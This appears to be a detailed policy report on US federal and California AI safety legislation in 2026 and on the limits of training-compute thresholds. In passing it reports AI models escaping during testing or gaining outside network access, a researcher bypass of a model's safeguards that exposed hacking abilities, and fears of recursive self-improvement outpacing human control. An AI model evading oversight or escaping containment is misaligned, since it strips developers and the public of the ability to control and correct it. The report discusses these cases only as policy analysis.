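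Anthropic's draft bill would instead leave the decision to a judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

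Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The advocates have a point, because the Commerce Department had stopped two of Anthropic's models in June with a letter, and under the draft it would have needed evidence of imminent mass harm and a judge's agreement to do the same. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting a power that the government has used against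 it.

Involving a judge need not cause a dangerous delay. One option in Anthropic's June framework is a temporary restriction that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. This could take effect as quickly as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act and give the developer a court decision sooner.

TechSpot mocks the damage figures, saying a model could apparently cause $999 million in damage and kill 49 people without being a problem. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, and counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 100 unrelated attacks that each caused $50 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no attack would come near the threshold.

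### Pre-emption of state law

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform AI framework that would pre-empt, or override, state laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

The Great American AI Act would override for three years any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Generally applicable laws and laws on the use of AI would remain in force.

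The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a state might still argue that the word "new" spares laws already in force. State whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three subjects. Their survival matters because the bill, unlike the earlier draft, contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

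The main problem is that the bill would override state rules for models it does not regulate. Its duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but its pre-emption applies to AI models of any size. New York could not restore transparency and incident-reporting duties for small models distilled from larger ones. Nor could a state, in order to reduce catastrophic risk, require outside tests of a specialized virus-design model trained with 10^24 operations. Congress could fix this by limiting pre-emption to the models that the federal law regulates.

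Supporters of pre-emption want companies to have one set of rules. The three states' frontier laws are so similar that this would help little now, but it would help more if their definitions diverged. Anthropic's June framework would allow pre-emption only if Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework, and only in the areas those rules cover. A three-year limit on pre-emption would offer some protection if the federal law proved weak, because states could legislate again when the limit expired without waiting for Congress.

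### A classified capability test

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), defines its scope by capability and sets no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Even the world's best model at designing biological viruses would presumably not qualify if it were poor at hacking.

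The order also creates a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the executive order's review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The order does not define "covered frontier model" and gave agencies until 1 August to do so.

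The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). Conner's October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

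### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order and before the voluntary framework existed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

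The letter reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass gave access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

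Commerce relied on two legal grounds. One was its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was its power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for its concern, but finds three aspects of the letter unprecedented:

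- Earlier policy aimed at a model's parameters or source code, not at the model itself.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet.
- The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

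An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and it withdrew both restrictions at the end of the month. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included detecting and addressing security risks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Another developer could not tell from this what level of risk is acceptable.

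### GPT-5.6 and the September Accord

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had since approved a broad launch.

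On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord's name does not imply a very high capability threshold. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. TechSpot says that what appears to be the same agreement relies largely on companies to police themselves.

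| Measure | What it covers | Is the criterion public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Only in outline; the tests and the threshold are secret |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Fable and Mythos | Lawyers have described the legal grounds, but the government has given no level of capability |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | One model | No |
| September Accord | Companies that signed | Coverage depends on signing, not on what a model can do |

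### Secrecy and discretion

Critics from different political camps say these measures amount to licensing. Conner, who works at a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had argued from the start that the order would create involuntary licensing, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Both have good evidence, because in June the government decided who could use each of these models. It is less clear how far their criticism still applies, since the controls are gone and the framework is secret.

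Just Security argued in June that the president cannot create a compulsory licensing system alone, because it would need a basis in an existing or new statute, and that courts would otherwise quickly block it. Commerce cited a statute in its letter to Anthropic, but it is doubtful that the statute authorizes compulsory licensing. An informal request like the one to OpenAI is harder to challenge because the company has agreed to it.

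Secret criteria also make it impossible to check whether the government treats companies equally. Some observers suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic, because the two were already in a legal dispute over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". That suspicion may be unfair, but the government cannot easily disprove it without a public standard. Conner imagines an administration giving the latest model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, calls the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blames a lack of preparation and expert staff.

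Security requires some discretion. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities most worry the agency. Officials may also have to act within hours on intelligence they cannot disclose. Conner accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks the controls on Fable may have been wise, depending on how serious the vulnerability was, but considers a federal statute urgent either way.

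These are good reasons to keep the test questions and some of the evidence secret, but not to hide which kinds of ability count, how long a review may last or how a developer can appeal. The government could also describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems autonomously, without revealing any test. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish an export control with technical criteria for all developers. Just Security calls for guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to resolve it.

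The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for final orders, publication with redactions, and notice to Congress. It would also make its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this might not prevent another letter like the one to Anthropic. Commerce based that letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and it could argue that this risk is a different ground from the one the bill covers. To prevent this, Congress would have to say in the bill whether the government can still use export controls to withdraw a model from the domestic market.

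## California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that would go further than the state laws already enacted. AB 1 would amend SB 53 to cover more models and let the state suspend a dangerous one. SB 27 would limit how much of their computing power the largest developers can use to build more capable AI. Neither bill is law, and both could change considerably. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

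Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor both bills. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new AI rules. Becerra takes office in January, so he would decide whether to sign the bills.

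### Whom AB 1 would cover

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, keeps SB 53's structure and makes most of it stricter. The table combines the official summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), with details from Mowshowitz and from Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

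| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | As the developer's own framework provides | Before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state, for large developers |
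| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours, or one hour if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Emergency orders | None | The state can suspend a model's training, use or release |

The lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP matches the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, falls outside SB 53 but would be a frontier model under AB 1. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP cost about $14 million, so many companies could become frontier developers without coming near the $100 million in yearly spending that brings the heavier duties. A specialized virus-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP would still fall outside the law.

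The spending test would change which companies count as large. An independent laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing can avoid SB 53's main duties but would be subject to AB 1's. A software company that earns $2 billion a year, has trained one frontier model and spends $60 million a year on such research is large under SB 53 but apparently would not be under AB 1. Research spending predicts the capability of a company's next model better than revenue does, but it is harder to check because the state has to decide which salaries and experiments count as frontier research.

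### Dangerous capability and self-improvement

According to Mowshowitz's guide to the bill, AB 1 restores "dangerous capability" as a separate term after lawmakers cut it from SB 53. However, the main duties in Bauer-Kahan's summary do not appear to depend on it. Developers would have to assess every frontier model for catastrophic risk, regardless of its capabilities, and large developers would get evaluators because of how much they spend.

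A separate definition of dangerous capability can still be useful, because a model can have a dangerous ability without posing much risk. Suppose a model could design a deadly virus but refuses almost every request to do so. Its developer could argue that the remaining risk is too small to be material, so a duty triggered by catastrophic risk might not apply, but one triggered by dangerous capability would. For a capability trigger to work, the definition has to make clear that testers should disregard the model's refusals. It also has to specify what they compare the model with, a point that caused trouble in SB 1047's first drafts.

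AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. In this process, AI systems build more capable successors, which can then do the same. The fear is that capabilities would grow too fast for people to keep control of the systems.

Self-improvement is an awkward addition to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts the deaths and damage from a single incident. It is not a harm in itself, and a company could be far into the process before anyone got hurt. This is a good reason to name it separately, so that developers must assess it early. But it is hard to decide where self-improvement begins. An engineer who asks a model to fix an error in training code is already using AI to improve AI, and the state has no reason to regulate this. A model that plans its own experiments and trains its successor without human direction is clearly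 improving itself. Much of the work at a leading laboratory could fall between these cases.

### Evaluators, reports and emergency orders

Under AB 1, the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers, so a developer could not pick a lenient auditor, as it can in Illinois. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the bill would have models independently evaluated at every step from development to deployment. If it does, the evaluators would also work with the company continuously rather than once a year.

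Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. AB 1 would expressly cover such losses of control, even if nobody is hurt, which could make many more incidents reportable. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing, so the state can already act against a careless developer, but only if it finds out what happened.

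The 24-hour deadline would be the shortest of the three states' deadlines for ordinary incidents. It would leave little time to investigate, so many reports would be provisional and some would be false alarms.

The duty to assess a model before internal use would help less in a case like OpenAI's, because a company has to run a model to assess it, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Preventing such an escape requires a secure test environment and someone to monitor the model in it. The embedded evaluators could check for both.

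If something still goes wrong, the Office of Emergency Services could issue an emergency order, which Bauer-Kahan's summary describes as a way to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. But she told Newsweek that the government could shut models down "if the risks are too high", which suggests that a dangerous test result might be enough to justify an order. Lawmakers should settle this in the text, because if the office has to wait for an incident, it cannot stop a model that has done no damage yet but could clearly do a lot.

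### SB 27's reports and limits

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cover far fewer companies than AB 1 but impose more on them. The most detailed account is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

The bill applies to "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the previous 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

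Each of these companies would publish a monthly report on what its frontier models can do and how it divides its compute among research and development, serving customers, and reducing risks. The report would also include surveys in which employees estimate how much AI helps them with their work. Rising estimates could be an early sign of self-improvement.

The bill's limits would take effect in two steps. From 1 April 2027, a company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. From the same date, it would also have to wait before using a new model for its own AI research. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of development and require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. The office would review the cap and the waiting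 period every quarter.

The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. Its starting date is ambitious because a California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year, and an earlier date requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### How a share cap works

Suppose the legislature sets the cap at 50 percent. A developer has a million identical chips and uses 700,000 of them for research and development. It can comply in two ways:

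| Chips used for | Before the cap | Complying with the same chips | Complying by buying more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | 700,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Customers and safety | 300,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |

In the last column, the developer does as much research as before but complies because it has bought 400,000 more chips for its customers and for safety work. A share cap therefore lets research grow as fast as the rest of the business. It also favours companies with many customers, since a laboratory that mostly does research uses little computing for anything else.

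Better training methods weaken the cap further. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year, then a year from now 500,000 chips will be able to do what a million can do today, which is more than the 700,000 the developer had for research before the cap. At that rate, cutting research to 500,000 chips delays each new level of capability by about six months, the time it takes for efficiency to rise by 40 percent. The real delay would be longer if the cap also slowed the experiments through which companies discover better methods.

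The cap limits the share of compute a developer can use for research, not what its models can do. A developer that used 45 percent of its compute for research could train a model able to shut down a power grid without violating the cap, while one that used 55 percent would violate it even if its models were harmless.

### The waiting period and speed limits

The waiting period restricts only some uses of a model. During it, a company could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it designs and trains frontier models. If the period were three months and the company last changed the model's parameters on 1 May, it could sell access immediately but could not use the model to develop a successor until August. Any later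 change to the parameters would apparently restart the waiting period.

This would slow self-improvement more directly than the cap does, because each generation of models would have to wait before helping to build the next. But it would not limit how capable any generation could be.

The powers the bill would give the Office of Emergency Services come closer to a capability limit than anything in the other pending bills described here. Mowshowitz reads the bill as potentially allowing "full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability advancement". A speed limit might restrict how much a company's best score on a set of tests could rise each quarter, while an absolute limit might forbid any model above a certain score. But the bill would only let the office create such a limit later, and the office would first have to choose a measure of capability and then decide what level is too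 high.

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options before using its powers. Such a requirement makes hasty or arbitrary limits less likely and gives companies findings they can challenge in court, but it could also take up much of the time the bill is supposed to provide.

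### Ways around SB 27

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but find several ways around it. Their main concern is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just below this threshold could outperform older, larger models that have completed the waiting period. A company could have the smaller model do its research and barely slow down. Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption for models below the threshold.

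A related weakness is that only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion test. If a company spends $3 billion a year but $2.2 billion goes to smaller models, it counts as spending $800 million and the bill does not cover it. Start-ups could also use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and the results might reach the developer.

Developers could also manipulate the measure of compute, because SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones with twice the rated speed, and memory limits its research so much that both kinds do the work equally fast. If it counts operations by rated speed, it would report a research share of 33 percent if it used the old chips and 67 percent if it did the same research on the new ones. The state could prevent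 this by prescribing one method for all developers.

Independent verification of the monthly reports would not start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself before then. A limit that depends on a company's own accounts needs verification from the first day, and the delay is probably the bill's easiest serious flaw to fix.

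The bill sets higher penalties than SB 53. For each violation, a court could fine a company up to $1 million a day or a percentage of its yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, exceeding the cap for 90 days could cost $90 million, which a company that spends billions on research could tolerate.

### Support and opposition

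The argument for SB 27 is mainly about competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies know their products could be catastrophically dangerous but will not risk falling behind. If so, each might accept a slower pace as long as its rivals had to slow down too, and a common cap would require that of every company it covers.

According to Mowshowitz, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also supports both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will support them. These are their personal views, not statements on behalf of their employers. Roon, a well-known commentator on AI, likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it caps shares of compute. The example of the developer that buys more chips shows that this doubt is reasonable.

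Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but his support for AB 1 assumes that lawmakers will fix its technical problems. He says he would not have supported anything like SB 27 a year ago, because the state might apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improvement is close enough to justify that risk. He expects critics to say the bills favour the largest companies, and replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies. This is more clearly true of SB 27 than of AB 1, which would also impose duties on smaller developers that have spent as little as $14 million on training.

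Lifland and colleagues worry instead that SB 27 will do too little and come too late. They think it might gain "a year or so" if things go very well. Other lawmakers want to go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a separate package from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### A state's power over national companies

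California has an unusually strong claim to regulate frontier developers because many of them have their headquarters there, but their data centres and customers are spread across the country. If SB 27's cap counts chips in Texas, California will in effect decide how a company may use equipment in another state. The US Constitution does not let states burden interstate commerce excessively. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere, but that law applied to meat sold in California. A limit on research is harder to defend on the same ground, because the result might never be sold in the state.

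Congress could also override the bills. Newsweek notes that the three-year pre-emption in the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposals. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which would have to be reintroduced in the Congress that begins in January, would pre-empt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. That would probably remove SB 27's monthly reports and much of AB 1, but SB 27's cap and waiting period might survive because they fall outside those subjects. California could then be left with limits on research but no power to require the reports it needs to enforce them.

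## How well training compute stands in for capability

Every law and bill described so far that sets a numerical threshold for models uses training compute, although legislators want to regulate capability or risk. Heim and Koessler defend this choice because compute rises with capability, a company can estimate it before training, it is a single number, and outsiders can check it. They add that compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. But they recommend compute only as a first filter, because it does not measure risk.

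Training compute is most closely linked to general ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly led to better predictions of text. Compute also predicts average scores across many tasks, though less well, and it is unreliable for any single task. For example, language models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems in a standard maths test, but researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. Such small models still seem to lack flexible reasoning across subjects. A compute threshold is therefore better at identifying models with broad ability than models with a single dangerous capability.

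### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 x 10^25 after two. About a month later, the compute needed would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold.

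| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^22 |

The last figure is below even 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Better estimates are hard to get because, as Erben and colleagues explain, experiments at the scale of the leading models are prohibitively expensive.

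Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that developers usually spend these savings on larger models, so the most advanced models still tend to use the most compute. This is a good reply if the law is meant to find the leaders, but not if it is meant to find everyone who has reached last year's level. Others can reach that level quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. This comparison measures time rather than compute, but it shows how soon anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability.

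*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by the AI developer Cohere, gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B. These examples are weaker evidence against using compute to stand in for capability than they look, because they compare the models' parameter counts (8 billion and 180 billion) rather than their training compute. Training a small model on a lot of text can take as much compute as training a large one on little.

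### Loopholes and proposed fixes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training compute threshold. It covers the EU's threshold and the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order.

| Technique | Effect | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | A detectable general improvement for about 14 percent more compute | Count fine-tuning if it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute |
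| Reusing a model to teach a new one, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a finished model with untrained parameters | 20 to 76 percent less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Using more compute at run time | About 100 times less training compute | Convert the extra run-time compute into training compute and add it |

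The 15 percent rule comes from a calculation about prediction error. A model's error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so a fall of 2 percent is statistically significant. Error is roughly proportional to compute to the power of -0.15, so a 2 percent fall takes 0.98^(-1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4 percent more. Under this rule, a model trained with 9 x 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 1.2 x 10^25 would stay below 10^26, because the fine-tuning is 13 percent of the original compute and would not be counted. California's SB 53 counts all of the developer's fine-tuning, so it would cover this model.

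California's rule is better here. A fall in average error is weak evidence of a particular dangerous ability, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Neither rule would catch a model far below the threshold that was fine-tuned this way.

The tenfold figure for reuse is a rough choice. Compute savings in the cited experiments range from twofold to 50-fold, mostly in models far smaller than today's leaders. Lowering the threshold tenfold would also cover student models trained from weak teacher models. New York's abandoned rule avoided this by covering only students of large teachers, but that approach requires the regulator to identify the teacher, which a developer could keep secret while selling only the student.

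Expanding a small model into a larger one saves compute because the larger model starts with parts that are already trained. In one experiment, models grown from a small one performed as well as ordinary models while using about half the compute. A threshold of 5 x 10^25 FLOP for expanded models would offset this saving, and a threshold of 2 x 10^25 FLOP would roughly offset the largest saving reported.

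Run-time compute is the hardest of the four to regulate. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length, or try many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can have the same effect as using about 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, the effect could match 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute, though this requires 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at run time, points out that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's order accounts for this.

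Pistillo and Villalobos thought the cost of using more compute per answer might deter developers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses a thousand times the compute costs $10. That is too much for a free chatbot but very little for a criminal trying to break into a bank.

Counting run-time compute toward a threshold is difficult because users largely decide how much to use after a model is released. Erben and colleagues would leave it out of developers' thresholds unless it is part of training. Tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code raise the same problem, since they can make a model more capable without further training. A regulator can allow for both by testing models with good tools and ample run-time compute, but it would then be measuring capability directly instead of inferring it from training compute.

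### Specialized models

Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 had found none that developers had publicly disclosed. A compute threshold high enough to single out leading chatbots therefore misses specialized biology models, some of which could be dangerous.

According to Cohere, Biden's order set the threshold for models that use biological sequence data at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. This was a partial solution, as it would have covered a virus-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The states copied the general threshold but not the biological one. Lower thresholds for particular fields are a sensible addition, although legislators have to know in advance which fields are dangerous.

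### Counting compute and checking the count

Even an honest provider can only estimate its compute. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and from parameters can differ by up to a factor of two. They propose requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the hardware method gives 1.4 x 10^25 FLOP and the parameter method gives 8 x 10^24, the mean is about 1.06 x 10^25, just above the EU's threshold.

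The paper favors the hardware method for a regulator that wants only one figure. It works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets, but it cannot show how much compute each technique used. A law that exempts some techniques therefore needs the parameter method too.

The hardware method also depends on how fully the chips were used. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on models made by further training existing ones, puts this additional training at 4.6 x 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. This is 2.2 times what the developer would have got by assuming the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. The difference hardly matters so far below the threshold, but a company that estimated 6 x 10^24 FLOP on the same assumption might have used 1.3 x 10^25.

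A model's compute total can depend much more on which operations the law counts than on the method of counting them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 x 10^13 operations to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss over 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were useful mainly for training that version of the program. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation. The same issue arises with language models that learn from their own attempts at a problem.

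Erben and colleagues think a provider should first notify the regulator when it commits its chips to the final training run, which they place between a few days and four weeks before training starts. Plans are less certain before then, and waiting until the end of training, which takes two to six months, would rule out preventive action. The first notice can contain little about risk because the model does not exist yet, so they would ask for more detail after training and again when the model is final.

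Reported training compute is harder to check from outside than the case for using it suggests. Cloud companies have records of how many chips a customer used, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US under Biden's executive order established an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

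A regulator could also infer compute from a model's benchmark scores and investigate models that seem too good for their reported compute. Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 x 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 10^24. A regulator might have suspected DeepSeek of under-reporting when it had trained an efficient model. Outside estimates are usually accurate enough to distinguish 10^24 FLOP from 10^26, but not 8 x 10^24 from 1.2 x 10^25.

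### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries, and another 22 models might belong on it. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 x 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 x 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much less certain. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train leading language models was growing roughly fivefold a year.

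Projections of how many models will exceed compute thresholds vary too widely for a legislature to plan a regulator's staffing from them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. By 2030, the scenarios range from 61 to 528. Erben and colleagues made projections for the EU's threshold at three dates up to August 2026, and their margins of error ran from 25 models to 2,007.

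David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes a US threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because he argues it is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models and could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). In October, he had warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). But Anthropic's June framework also has a revenue or spending test, which would exempt most start-ups. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU's rules, which have no such test.

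### A fixed threshold or a moving one

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare local companies.

A one-off increase would soon be out of date too. Erben and colleagues consider three ways to keep adjusting the figure: a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run; reviews at fixed intervals; or continuous assessment by an expert body, which they tentatively prefer.

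If a formula set the threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run, which is now 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 x 10^25. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, in two years it will be 1.25 x 10^28 and the threshold will be 1.25 x 10^27. The table shows which models each threshold would then cover.

| Model in two years' time | Fixed at 10^25 | Fixed at 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run |
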